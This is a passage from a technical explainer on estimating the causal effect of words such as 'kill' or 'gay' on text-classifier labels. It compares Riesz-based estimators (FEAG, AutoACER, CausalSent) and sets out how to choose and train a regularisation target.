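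### Learning the weights without the propensity

Propensities in text are often very close to 0 or 1, where small mistakes have large consequences. Estimating 0.005 when the truth is 0.01 turns a weight of 100 into 200. Chernozhukov and colleagues avoid the division by learning the weight itself. By the Riesz representation theorem, the correct weight α₀ satisfies

E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] = E[α₀(Z) f(Z)]

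for every function f of the text whose square has a finite average. This α₀ is the Riesz representer, and for a feature that is either present or absent it equals the propensity weight above.

To learn it, one would like to minimise the mean squared error of a candidate α:

E[(α(Z) − α₀(Z))²] = E[α(Z)²] − 2E[α₀(Z)α(Z)] + E[α₀(Z)²]

The last term doesn't depend on α, so it can go. The middle term still contains the unknown α₀, but putting α in place of f in the theorem turns it into −2E[α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)]. This leaves the Riesz loss:

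E[α(Z)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))]

Computing this loss requires only the texts and their counterfactuals. A network that minimises it can learn moderate weights where a propensity model would produce extreme ones, but it can't make up for a lack of overlap. If the correct weight is 100 and the network outputs 30, the estimate has less variance but more bias.

In FEAG, a single BERT encoder represents the text and feeds two linear layers, or heads. One predicts the label, giving g, and the other outputs the weights α. Chernozhukov and colleagues justify sharing the encoder by proving that, for this average, it is enough to know how the label varies with α₀. The features that help to predict the weights are therefore the most useful ones for g. Their network, RieszNet, adds a loss term that pushes the average weighted residual towards zero, so that the direct estimate already includes the correction.

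They tested RieszNet on simulated outcomes for 747 premature infants, with 25 recorded characteristics each. The root-mean-square error of the doubly robust estimate was 0.147 with shared layers and 0.411 with separate networks for the two tasks. They also compared RieszNet with DragonNet, which Shi, Blei and Veitch (2019) introduced in *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*. DragonNet has three heads, which predict the outcome with the treatment, the outcome without it, and the propensity. RieszNet's mean absolute error was 0.110, against 0.146 for DragonNet. Without the residual correction it was 0.123, so the correction accounted for about a third of the improvement over DragonNet. These results only modestly support using the method on text, because a table of 25 characteristics is much easier to adjust for than a paragraph of prose.

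FEAG keeps the residual correction. AutoACER trains the same kind of two-headed network but uses only the average of g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) as its estimate, because Kumar and colleagues found that adding the residuals made the estimates worse on their synthetic text. They also left out RieszNet's extra loss term. Their "Riesz estimate" is therefore a direct estimate from a network that was also trained on a second task, and it is no longer doubly robust.

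The weights that FEAG learns for real comments follow the theory only loosely. Bansal and Sharma print eight of them, for comments with and without "kill". As the theory predicts, two comments that use the word in a context they consider violent have lower weights (1.69 and 1.87) than two that use it in a less violent context (6.13 and 6.14). But one of the supposedly less violent comments is about a desire to kill people for Islamic State, and the other is about who is killing women. Two comments without "kill" have weights of −0.56 and −0.82, which can't be correct, since 1/(1 − e(X)) is never less than 1.

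### When the text gives the feature away

One can delete a single word from an email before modelling its propensity, but not an attribute such as politeness, which is spread throughout the text. Anyone who reads the email knows whether it is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1, and overlap seems impossible. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that adjusting for less of the text can often avoid this problem.

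An email may contain some wording that reflects only its politeness, such as "please", and some that reflects other things, such as its topic. The topic may affect both how politely people write and how fast they get an answer, so the estimate has to adjust for it. Adjusting for "please" is unnecessary and would leave no impolite emails to compare with. Gui and Veitch prove that nobody has to sort the words by hand, because it is enough to adjust for two numbers per text: the expected outcome if the text had the attribute, and the expected outcome if it did not. The proof assumes that overlap holds once the wording that reflects only the attribute is removed, and that readers always perceive the attribute as the writer intended. It also concerns a slightly different quantity from τ, one that averages over texts that have the attribute and excludes any influence through wording that the attribute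 and the topic shape jointly.

The estimator trains DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with three heads like DragonNet's. It then predicts the attribute from the two predicted outcomes, which is far easier than predicting it from the text, and applies a residual correction. It was tested on 10,685 Amazon music reviews. The attribute was whether a review gave five stars or only one or two, and the outcomes were simulated with a true effect of 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the estimator's average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a direct estimate, and it was more accurate in seven of them.

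The two methods differ more in their confidence intervals. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time with the new method, and 0% to 2% of the time with the direct estimate. The direct estimate's intervals are far too narrow because they don't account for error in the model of the outcome. The new method's intervals are also too narrow to be treated as true 95% intervals.

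They also studied real complaints to a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After they adjusted for the text, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 points. The direct estimate was almost the same, at 19.5, so adjusting for the text changed the estimate much more here than the residual correction did.

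For "kill", the method would help with wording that makes the word easy to guess but is unrelated to toxicity, such as "They want to ___ the bill", where few words fit the gap. It would not help with violent language, which predicts both the word and the label. If nearly every violent comment contained "kill", there would be almost none without the word to compare them with, however the text was represented.

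### Errors when the true effect is known

Measuring the errors requires data with a known effect. Bansal and Sharma made such data from CivilComments. They first trained a classifier to predict toxicity from the text and used its prediction to stand for the writer's intent. They put "Treated" in front of comments with one prediction and "Untreated" in front of the others, but swapped the marker in 1%, 5% or 10% of cases, a percentage called the overlap. They then drew new labels so that the marker had a true effect of exactly 0.10, 0.30 or 0.50. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

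| True effect | Overlap | BERT: direct | BERT: propensity | BERT: Riesz | DistilBERT: direct | DistilBERT: propensity | DistilBERT: Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 8.4 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 1.8 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 1% | 22.1 | 29.0 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 4.4 | 23.6 | 2.9 | 13.9 | 20.5 | 0.2 |
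| 0.30 | 10% | 4.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 | 17.0 | 61.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 36.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 |

The propensity and Riesz columns both include the residual correction, so they differ mainly in how the weights were learned. Riesz has the lowest error in 15 of the 18 comparisons. With at least 5% overlap, its error is at most 3 points. At 1% overlap, it remains accurate with BERT but is off by about 16 points with DistilBERT when the effect is 0.30 or 0.50. The propensity version does worse than no correction in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

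Single runs are less reliable than they appear in the table. Bansal and Sharma describe the figures as mean absolute errors over three runs, but they report a spread of 5.3 for BERT's error of 0.6. Three absolute errors that average 0.6 can't vary that much. The table must show the error of the average estimate, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. An estimate from a single training run at 1% overlap could easily be off by 5 points.

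The reported Riesz losses show that the weights become less accurate as overlap falls. The lowest possible loss is −E[α₀²], and a network's loss exceeds it by the mean squared error of its weights. In these data the minimum is about −101 at 1% overlap, −21 at 5% and −11 at 10%. The best reported validation losses are about −69, −18 and −10. These exclude a figure of −61 at 10%, which is too low to be possible and probably belongs in the 1% row. A typical weight was therefore off by roughly 6 at 1% overlap, 2 at 5% and 1 at 10%.

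On real data, the choice of estimator can change the target considerably. For "kill" in CivilComments, the Riesz estimate with BERT was 15.8 points, the direct one 18.5 and the propensity one 36.3. For high scores in IMDB, the propensity estimate was 45 points, below the Riesz estimate of 53, with a spread of 10 between runs. Nobody knows the true values. Riesz did best in the simulations, but unlike real comments, these had a perfectly clean edit and a single yes-or-no confounder.

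Kumar and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation instead. In the synthetic sentences, the genre is correlated with praise or criticism, and in the real texts, the attribute is correlated with the label. In the next table, κ is the proportion of examples that follow this pattern, so 0.5 means no correlation. The true effect is zero for the synthetic sentences, and Kumar and colleagues expected it to be zero for the real texts. Each cell gives the direct estimate, then the Riesz estimate.

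| Data and feature | κ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, praise and criticism visible | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Synthetic, praise and criticism hidden | −0.01 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Tweets, dialect | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
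| Comments, race | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
| Comments, gender | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Comments, religion | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

The Riesz estimate is clearly better than the direct estimate only in the first dataset, and only when the correlation is strong. Even there, the Riesz estimate reaches 0.15 at κ = 0.99, when about eight of the 800 training sentences break the pattern. On the real texts, it is generally no better than the direct estimate, and it is worse for race and gender. This may be because AutoACER's version has no residual correction.

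The estimates for real texts have another problem. Kumar and colleagues strengthened the correlation by keeping fewer minority examples, which they chose by attribute and label together, and no estimator could correct for this selection from the remaining texts alone. For example, a group of tweets whose wording leaves the sentiment open might have 90 positive and 90 negative tweets in each dialect. At κ = 0.9, one minority tweet in nine would remain, leaving 90 positive and 10 negative tweets in one dialect and 10 positive and 90 negative in the other. The share of positive tweets would then differ by 80 percentage points between the dialects, although dialect had no effect on the labels themselves. The difference would be much smaller among tweets with an obvious sentiment, so an average of 0.27 is not surprising.

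Bansal and Sharma avoided this when they strengthened the correlation between "kill" and toxicity. They chose which comments to discard based on the word and a prediction from the text, without using the actual label. Discarding comments this way reduces overlap but doesn't change how readers respond to a given comment. Practitioners with filtered data should check whether the filter depended on the labels. If it did, they need to adjust the estimates for the sampling rates before using them.

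### CausalSent

Frees and Pollack built CausalSent to improve on FEAG's estimates. Like FEAG, it has one encoder and two heads. Its loss has four parts: the error in predicting sentiment, the Riesz loss, a penalty on large parameters, and a penalty for departing from the estimated effect. The encoder is a DistilBERT model, and in their main tests they froze it and trained only the heads. To make counterfactuals, they added the word to the start of reviews that lacked it and masked it in reviews that had it.

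For these tests they added an irrelevant word, such as "asparagus", to half of the IMDB reviews and flipped labels until the word had a chosen effect on the label. They trained the two heads either together or in alternate epochs, and used only 500 reviews when alternating.

| True effect | Estimate, trained together | Mean absolute error | Estimate, trained alternately | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
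| −0.50 | −0.474 | 0.055 | −0.387 | 0.113 |
| −0.25 | −0.274 | 0.024 | −0.319 | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 0.271 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.465 | 0.112 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

These are good results, but the experiment didn't test what FEAG's did. Frees and Pollack chose the reviews at random, so the word had no connection with the rest of the text and there was no confounding to remove. Simply comparing the labels of reviews with and without "asparagus" would have given the right answer.

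CausalSent reports errors two to three times smaller than FEAG's at 1% overlap, but it compares its results with FEAG's DistilBERT figures, which were off by 31% to 59% of the true effect. With BERT, FEAG's errors at the same overlap were 27%, 2% and 3%. CausalSent's errors were between 10% and 22% on an easier problem.

The estimates were also sensitive to the design. The figures above come from a linear sentiment head. With a more complex head and joint training, the average estimates ranged from −0.07 to 0.03, whatever the true effect. With alternating training, the complex head gave an estimate of +0.25 when the true effect was −0.25. When Frees and Pollack also trained the encoder, some estimates fell outside the range from −1 to 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. Separate encoders for the two heads also gave inaccurate estimates. On CivilComments, without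 retuning, CausalSent overestimated effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

For "love", Frees and Pollack used the alternating version because it was more stable. They estimated an effect of 2.9 points, compared with a raw figure of 18.4. The estimate is the average of runs with three different penalty strengths, which gave between 2.3 and 3.4. Although the runs agree, the same version was off by 5 to 13 points on known effects. Those tests used far fewer reviews, but the true figure here could still be zero or 10. A separate estimate for reviews that already contain "love" was −0.7, but they do not trust it because they had no suitable test for that version. The case for a small effect depends at least as much on their reading of the reviews as on the estimate.

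CausalSent provides almost no evidence on whether matching an effect improves a classifier. Frees and Pollack report a test accuracy of 87.4% for their best sentiment model, but they don't report accuracy for the same model without the penalty, or accuracy on minority reviews. That model also used complex heads and a partly unfrozen encoder, the choices that ruined the effect estimates in their other experiments.

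### Whether the argument is circular

A sceptic could object that this approach is circular. Standard training overweights "kill" because the word and violent language occur together in the data. The estimate of the word's effect comes from the same data, and often from the same BERT, so it is unclear why it should be any better.

Estimating τ is easier than classifying every text correctly, partly because τ is an average, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel. More importantly, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is a product of two errors. Gui and Veitch prove that their estimator is reliable in large samples if, among other conditions, the error in the outcome model shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of texts. For 10,000 texts, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, which allows for a mediocre model, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01.

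The estimator also weights the data differently from standard training. In the example, the 40 calm comments with "kill" make up 4% of the data, so getting many of them wrong adds little to the standard training loss. But these comments show how little "kill" affects the label by itself, and each counts 20 times in the residual correction. FEAG's simulations show that the correction can reduce error. With BERT, 5% overlap and a true effect of 0.50, the direct estimate was off by 17.4 points and the Riesz estimate by 1.5. The objection is therefore not true in general, though it holds in several common situations.

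One problem is having too few of the rare examples. With 4 calm comments containing "kill" instead of 40, each would have a weight of 200, and a single changed label would move the estimate by 0.2. With none, g has to predict the labels of such comments by extrapolating from other kinds, and there are no residuals to correct its predictions.

Another problem arises when both heads lack the same information. Suppose the shared encoder can't distinguish violent comments from calm ones. The label head predicts 0.68 with "kill" and 0.13 without it, as before. The other head can only learn that one comment in five contains the word, which gives weights of 5 and −1.25. The residuals now average to zero both with and without the word, so the correction is zero and the estimate is 0.68 − 0.13 = 0.55, with nothing in the output to reveal the problem.

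Memorisation has a similar result. A large network can fit the labels of all its training texts, including the rare ones, which leaves no residuals to average. FEAG therefore computes its estimates on held-out texts. Chernozhukov and colleagues discuss cross-fitting, which trains on part of the data, computes residuals on the rest and then rotates the parts. In one simulation with their random-forest estimator, cross-fitting raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 83.5% to 95.3%. Shi and colleagues found that using held-out data made DragonNet less accurate on the infant data, with an error of 0.20, compared with 0.11 when they used all the data for both steps. There are only 747 infants, so holding some back leaves few for each step. CausalSent doesn't use cross-fitting, which Frees and Pollack list as a needed improvement.

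AutoACER has no residual correction, so this defence doesn't apply to its estimates. Kumar and colleagues rely instead on the claim that training is robust to errors in the estimates. The defence also doesn't help with hidden confounders, star-rating labels or filters that depend on the label, because more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

A practitioner can check most of this in advance on the actual dataset by adding a marker with a known effect, as Bansal and Sharma did, and tying it to a property of the text that predicts the label. Exceptions to this association should be about as frequent as they are for the real word. If several training runs recover the known effect, the estimate for the real word is somewhat trustworthy. If they don't, it is safer to set the target by labelling a few hundred counterfactual texts.

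## Choosing the target: the estimated effect, zero, or a value set by policy

After estimating a feature's effect, the practitioner has to choose the effect the classifier should learn. Matching the estimate keeps the useful information in a feature like "8/10". Zero suits an attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as a writer's dialect, even when the labels depend on it. Users of FEAG can also set the target to another value before they train the final classifier.

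Bansal and Sharma describe this as a way to trade accuracy on the majority group against accuracy on the minority. If 100 otherwise borderline comments contain "kill" and 70 of them are toxic, a classifier with a large learned effect for the word calls them all toxic and is right about the 70 in the majority. A classifier that ignores the word may call them all harmless and be right about the 30 in the minority. With an effect in between, the classifier calls only some of them toxic. However, Bansal and Sharma tested only zero and estimated effects as targets, and zero did not always give the higher average group accuracy, so it is unclear how finely the target controls the trade-off.

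### The case for zero

The main theoretical argument for zero comes from Veitch and colleagues. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a feature if

f(Z(t)) = f(Z(t′))

for all values t and t′ and almost every text, where Z(t) is the text as it would have been if the feature had the value t. This is stricter than a learned effect of zero. A classifier that raises its prediction by 0.3 for half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest has a learned effect of zero, but it isn't invariant.

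Counterfactual texts are often unavailable, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that can be checked in ordinary data. The right condition depends on how the labels arose. If the label comes first and shapes the text, as a star rating does, an invariant classifier's predictions must have the same distribution with and without the feature among texts that share a label. If the text determines the label and a hidden confounder links the feature to the label, the two distributions must match over all texts. In each case, the penalty measures the distance between the two distributions.

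A poorly chosen penalty can count against a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 comedy reviews are positive, but only 40 of 100 horror reviews are. A classifier that gets every review right predicts "positive" twice as often for comedies. A penalty that compares the genres over all texts would penalise this difference, but one that compares them within each label would not, because there the predictions are the same for both genres.

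Veitch and colleagues saw similar problems in Amazon reviews where the label came first. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant feature. Switching that feature changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the within-label penalty and 2.8% with the overall penalty, which reduced accuracy when it was strong. In another test, the classifier had to recognise clothing reviews whatever their sentiment. The overall penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

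Invariance also comes with a guarantee about new data. If the causal structure and the share of each label stay the same, and only the non-causal link between feature and label changes, then the most accurate invariant classifier on the training data is also the most accurate invariant classifier on the new data. Some further conditions apply when the text determines the label. This guarantee compares invariant classifiers only with each other. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance gives the best worst-case performance of any classifier if, among other conditions, the association is purely spurious. This roughly means that the feature and the wording it influences add nothing to the evidence in the rest of the text, which is true of "Spielberg" but not of "8/10".

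Meeting the conditions on ordinary data also puts no limit on how often the switch changes a prediction, as Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. For example, suppose half of all comments are violent and half are calm, and "kill" appears in half of each. A classifier could call violent comments toxic only when the word is absent, and calm ones toxic only when it is present. It would call half of the comments with the word toxic, and half of those without it, so it would pass the overall test even though every switch changes its prediction. Comparing each text with its counterfactual would reveal these changes.

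Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only what the feature does not influence. If the feature is a single word, the classifier may still be able to use most of the text. A writer's race may influence topic, vocabulary and spelling, and if it influences everything in a tweet, the only invariant classifier gives every tweet the same prediction. A team that wants a zero target for such an attribute has to use a narrower edit.

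### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from those needed for a correct prediction. In one of its examples, a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time in the first sentence but "will not grow" in the second. The sentences contradict each other, but nobody could tell if "not" were replaced with a blank.

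Two probabilities describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a text with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a text with neither, adding the feature produces the label. The word "Spielberg" has low values of both for the label "positive review". For the label "contradiction", "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, since many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

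Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having RoBERTa fill in replacements in a sample of 20 examples and labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is tiny, but the standard error of the negation estimate is only about 0.09, so the contrast with punctuation is clear.

Forcing a model to ignore a necessary feature harms its accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation, accuracy on minority examples fell sharply. Removing "!!", which they had artificially tied to one label, made little difference. In a second experiment, they trained a model only on sentence pairs with high overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially where the second sentence followed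 from the first. They suggest that such pairs need different knowledge, for instance that northern Canada is cold, which breaking the correlation would not supply.

*Informativeness and Invariance* discusses the stricter view that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Joshi and colleagues reject this view for necessary features, because the true label depends on them.

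One of Veitch and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this, but it supports weakening the correlation between negation and contradiction, not a target of zero for deleting "not". On MNLI, they penalised differences associated with negation words, and accuracy on the worst group improved greatly with little loss in overall accuracy. But they used the within-label penalty, which is zero for a classifier that gets every pair right, however much it relies on "not".

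Zero can be the right target when an edit removes a negation without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava used a program to rewrite a sentence claiming that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form. The rewrite had no negation but still contradicted the first sentence in the pair, so the model's prediction should stay the same.

### When one average is a poor target

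Matching the average effect can fail on "not" as badly as invariance does. Imagine 300 sentence pairs without "not". In 100 the second sentence follows from the first, in 100 it contradicts the first, and in 100 it does neither. Negating the second sentence swaps the labels of the first two groups and leaves the third unchanged. The label changes in 200 pairs, but there are still 100 contradictions, so the average effect of "not" on the "contradiction" label is zero.

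Joshi and colleagues mention the idea of training a model to match a feature's necessity and sufficiency instead, but they did not try it. In this example, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.5, and they don't cancel. This approach would need counterfactual examples that change one specific feature.

The effect of "8/10" has a stable direction, but its size varies between reviews. Suppose a high score should raise the probability of "positive" by 0.10 in a plainly worded review and by 0.90 in an ambiguous one, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average effect is then 0.50. For a plainly negative review, the right probability might be 0.05 without the score and 0.15 with it. A classifier that adds 0.50 for the score in every review gives this one 0.55 and calls it positive, so it makes the mistake the method was supposed to prevent even though it matches the target exactly. A classifier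 trained to a target of zero would get this review right but would ignore the score in ambiguous reviews, where it is most informative.

A practitioner could train a classifier on reviews with the scores removed, use its predictions to sort the reviews into negative, unclear and positive, and estimate an effect for each group. Neither FEAG nor AutoACER does this. The drawback is that the groups would be small. FEAG's IMDB set has 1,354 training reviews, so three groups would average about 450 each, and few of the clearly negative reviews would contain a high score.

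### When the labels are biased

An estimated effect measures a word's influence on the dataset's labels, which may reflect the prejudices of the people who supplied them. Bansal and Sharma used their estimator to look for this bias in CivilComments, whose toxicity labels come from crowd workers. Half the comments in their balanced data are toxic, so the raw gap below is roughly the percentage of comments containing the word that are toxic, minus 50.

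| Word | Estimated effect (points) | Toxic share of comments with the word | Raw gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 22.3 | 66% | 16 |
| racist | 14.6 | 75% | 25 |
| black | 12.9 | 69% | 19 |
| white | 9.9 | 67% | 17 |
| hate | 5.8 | 68% | 18 |
| you're | 2.0 | 58% | 8 |
| president | 0.2 | 55% | 5 |
| guys | 0.1 | 58% | 8 |

Bansal and Sharma expected a large effect for "racist" and none for "guys", and the estimates agree. They interpret the effects of "gay" and "black" as possible annotator bias, since neither word should make a comment toxic. A classifier that matched these estimates would preserve the bias and treat "gay" as stronger evidence of toxicity than "racist".

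The table doesn't prove that the annotators were prejudiced. "White" has a larger estimated effect than "hate", so the estimator may not have fully separated the effect of the words from that of heated arguments about race. For "gay", the estimate is larger than the raw gap, which can be correct only if comments with the word are otherwise milder than average. That is possible, but nobody has checked it.

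Some of the effect may also be real. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Those predictions should be equal, but the predictions for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should differ, because only the first is a common insult.

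Replacing one group's name with another usually leaves a harmless comment harmless, but it can remove the insult from a toxic one. In one version of their method, Garg and colleagues therefore penalised unequal predictions only for comments labelled non-toxic. This rule still relies on the annotators' labels, so the penalty does not apply to a harmless comment about gay people that they wrongly marked as toxic.

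As a remedy, Bansal and Sharma propose regularising towards effects on a debiased label, but they leave this to future work and don't explain how to obtain such a label. A team could ask a wider range of people to relabel a sample. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements, drew 25,500 comments from the same dataset, with a third chosen for mentioning LGBTQ people and a third for mentioning African Americans. Someone would still have to decide whose judgement counts when the raters disagree.

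Relabelling is also partly circular. Calling the effect of "gay" a bias assumes that the right effect is about zero, and anyone who assumes that can set the target to zero without new labels. Relabelling is more useful for a word like "hate", whose right effect nobody knows in advance. It would also correct the labels used in the ordinary training loss, which a zero target leaves unchanged. With the old labels, a classifier trained not to rely on "gay" could still learn the same prejudice from "lesbian" or "pride".

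Matching the estimated effect can also preserve a bias that comes from how the data was assembled. AutoACER rounds its estimates to a short list of values. For the tweets with the strongest correlation, either estimator would therefore give dialect a target of 0.3, although Kumar and colleagues expected dialect to have no effect.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice for each text. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. Each "dependent" label had to be justified by citing the specific content that should differ. In their main experiments, they trained only on the invariant pairs. They acknowledge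 that the labels are contestable value judgements, and are withholding their evaluation rubrics to avoid presenting them as ground truth. A team training a text classifier could sort its counterfactual pairs the same way and apply a zero target only to the invariant ones.

### A procedure for picking a target

1. Define the edit. Deleting "gay", replacing it with "straight" and rephrasing the whole comment are different switches and may need different targets.

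2. Find out where the labels came from. If they came before the text, as star ratings do, match the estimate only if the feature will be about as strong a clue where the classifier will be used.

3. Decide whether the feature may count at all. If law or policy rules it out, set the target to zero whatever the estimate, but exclude texts like "That's so gay", where the switch should change the label.

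4. If the feature may count, have people label both versions of about 200 texts, and record the changes in each direction when the feature is switched on. With 3 changes to "toxic" and 2 to "harmless", zero is a good target. With 40 and 2, the target is 38/200, or 0.19. With 40 and 38, the average is 0.01 but the word matters in 39% of the texts, so the practitioner should set separate targets for different contexts, or drop the target and collect more examples of the rare combinations.

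5. If nobody can label the pairs, use the estimate from the training data only if the same estimator recovers a known effect planted in that data. If it doesn't, a value between zero and the estimate is safer than the estimate itself, because leftover confounding usually pushes the estimate in the direction of the correlation.

6. Train with two or three candidate targets and compare the errors in each group on fresh texts. A forum that removes comments automatically may prefer a lower target for "kill", since a high one will delete more harmless posts. If a moderator reads every flagged comment first, a higher target may be acceptable.

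## Writing and training the penalty

Once the practitioner has a target, training needs a term that grows as the learned effect moves away from it. For one text, Bansal and Sharma write the loss as

L + (λ/m) Σⱼ (f(Xʲ, 1) − f(Xʲ, 0) − τʲ)²

L is the ordinary classification loss, here cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. There are m features, and the raised j is the number of a feature, not a power. For feature j, τʲ is the target effect and Xʲ is the rest of the text. The bracket is the gap between the learned effect on this text and the target. The output f has to be a probability because τʲ is a difference between two probabilities. The strength λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to L, and λ = 0 gives standard training.

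AutoACER's loss, in the same notation, is

L + R Σⱼ E[(f(Z) − f(Z′ʲ) − τʲ)²]

Here Z is the original text, Z′ʲ is a counterfactual text with attribute j switched, and R is the strength. E is an average over possible counterfactuals, since a language model could rewrite the same tweet in many ways.

FEAG averages the squared errors over the features, while AutoACER adds them up. If ten features each miss their target by 0.2, the penalty before weighting is 0.04 in FEAG and 0.4 in AutoACER. Adding nine harmless features to a FEAG list of one therefore cuts the weight on the original feature to a tenth, so λ needs retuning whenever the list changes. In AutoACER the weight on each attribute stays the same as more are added, but the total penalty can exceed the classification loss.

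AutoACER also subtracts the counterfactual's prediction from the original's, whichever of the two has the feature, whereas FEAG always subtracts the prediction for the version without the feature from the prediction for the version with it. This difference can change what the classifier learns.

Bansal and Sharma report no results for their penalty because they found the version of FEAG that changes the training data easier to scale and optimise. Most of the evidence on how a penalty behaves in practice comes from Kumar and colleagues.

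### One training step

Take a comment that contains "kill", has the label "toxic", and has a target of 0.10 for the word. The classifier processes the comment as written and gives it a 0.80 probability of being toxic. It then processes a copy without "kill" and gives that 0.40. The difference d is 0.40, which misses the target by 0.30, so the penalty is 0.09. The gradient of the penalty is

2(d − τ) × [∇f(X, 1) − ∇f(X, 0)]

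where ∇f is the change in the network's parameters that raises a prediction fastest. Training moves against the gradient. Since d is too large here, the penalty lowers the prediction for the version with "kill" and raises the one for the copy.

The next table shows the push on each version's score, the number the last layer produces before the network converts it into a probability. A positive push makes "toxic" more likely.

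| | Comment with "kill" | Copy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Push from the classification loss | +0.20 | none |
| Push from the penalty at strength 1 | −0.096 | +0.144 |
| Total at strength 1 | +0.104 | +0.144 |
| Total at strength 10 | −0.76 | +1.44 |

At strength 1 both scores rise, and the copy's rises faster. To raise the copy's score, the classifier has to use signs of toxicity in the rest of the comment, so it relies less on the word. But the copy has no label of its own, and if deleting "kill" does make this comment harmless, the penalty pushes the copy's score in the wrong direction.

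The penalty has little effect on a classifier that is already very confident. With predictions of 0.999 and 0.001, the penalty is 0.81, nine times as large as before, but its gradient with respect to each score is only about 0.002 because the curve that converts scores into probabilities is almost flat at its ends. Including the penalty from the start is therefore better than adding it after standard training.

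Penalising one feature doubles the number of texts the network must process, and penalising ten requires eleven versions of each text. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, should switch off the same parts for every version of a text. Otherwise two identical texts would get different predictions, and this noise would enter the penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so a practitioner with too few labelled examples of calm comments containing "kill" could also compute it on unlabelled ones, though neither FEAG nor AutoACER does so.

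### Strength and rounding

Kumar and colleagues try R = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and train for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). In their main comparison, they keep the combination of R and epoch with the highest overall accuracy on validation data.

To compare these strengths roughly, suppose that relying more on a word reduces the classification loss by 0.5 per unit of learned effect. Training settles where the penalty rises at the same rate, 2R(d − τ) = 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.25/R between the learned effect and the target. The gap is 0.25 at R = 1, 0.025 at R = 10 and 0.00025 at R = 1,000, where the learned effect almost equals the target.

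Choosing the penalty's strength by overall validation accuracy is convenient because it doesn't require knowing which attributes are spurious. But if the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, relying on a spurious attribute also raises validation accuracy, so this will tend to select a weak penalty.

For tweets and comments, Kumar and colleagues round their estimates to −1, −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. For the synthetic sentences, they add −0.7, −0.3 and 0.7 to the list. They don't explain the rounding. It hides some small differences between estimates but exaggerates others, since 0.19 becomes 0.1 and 0.21 becomes 0.3. The shorter list is also not symmetric around zero, so an effect of 0.3 stays at 0.3, while −0.3 must become −0.1 or −0.5. The sign depends on which dialect a team codes as 1, and that arbitrary choice should not affect the size of the target.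 The loss accepts any number, so a practitioner can leave the rounding out.

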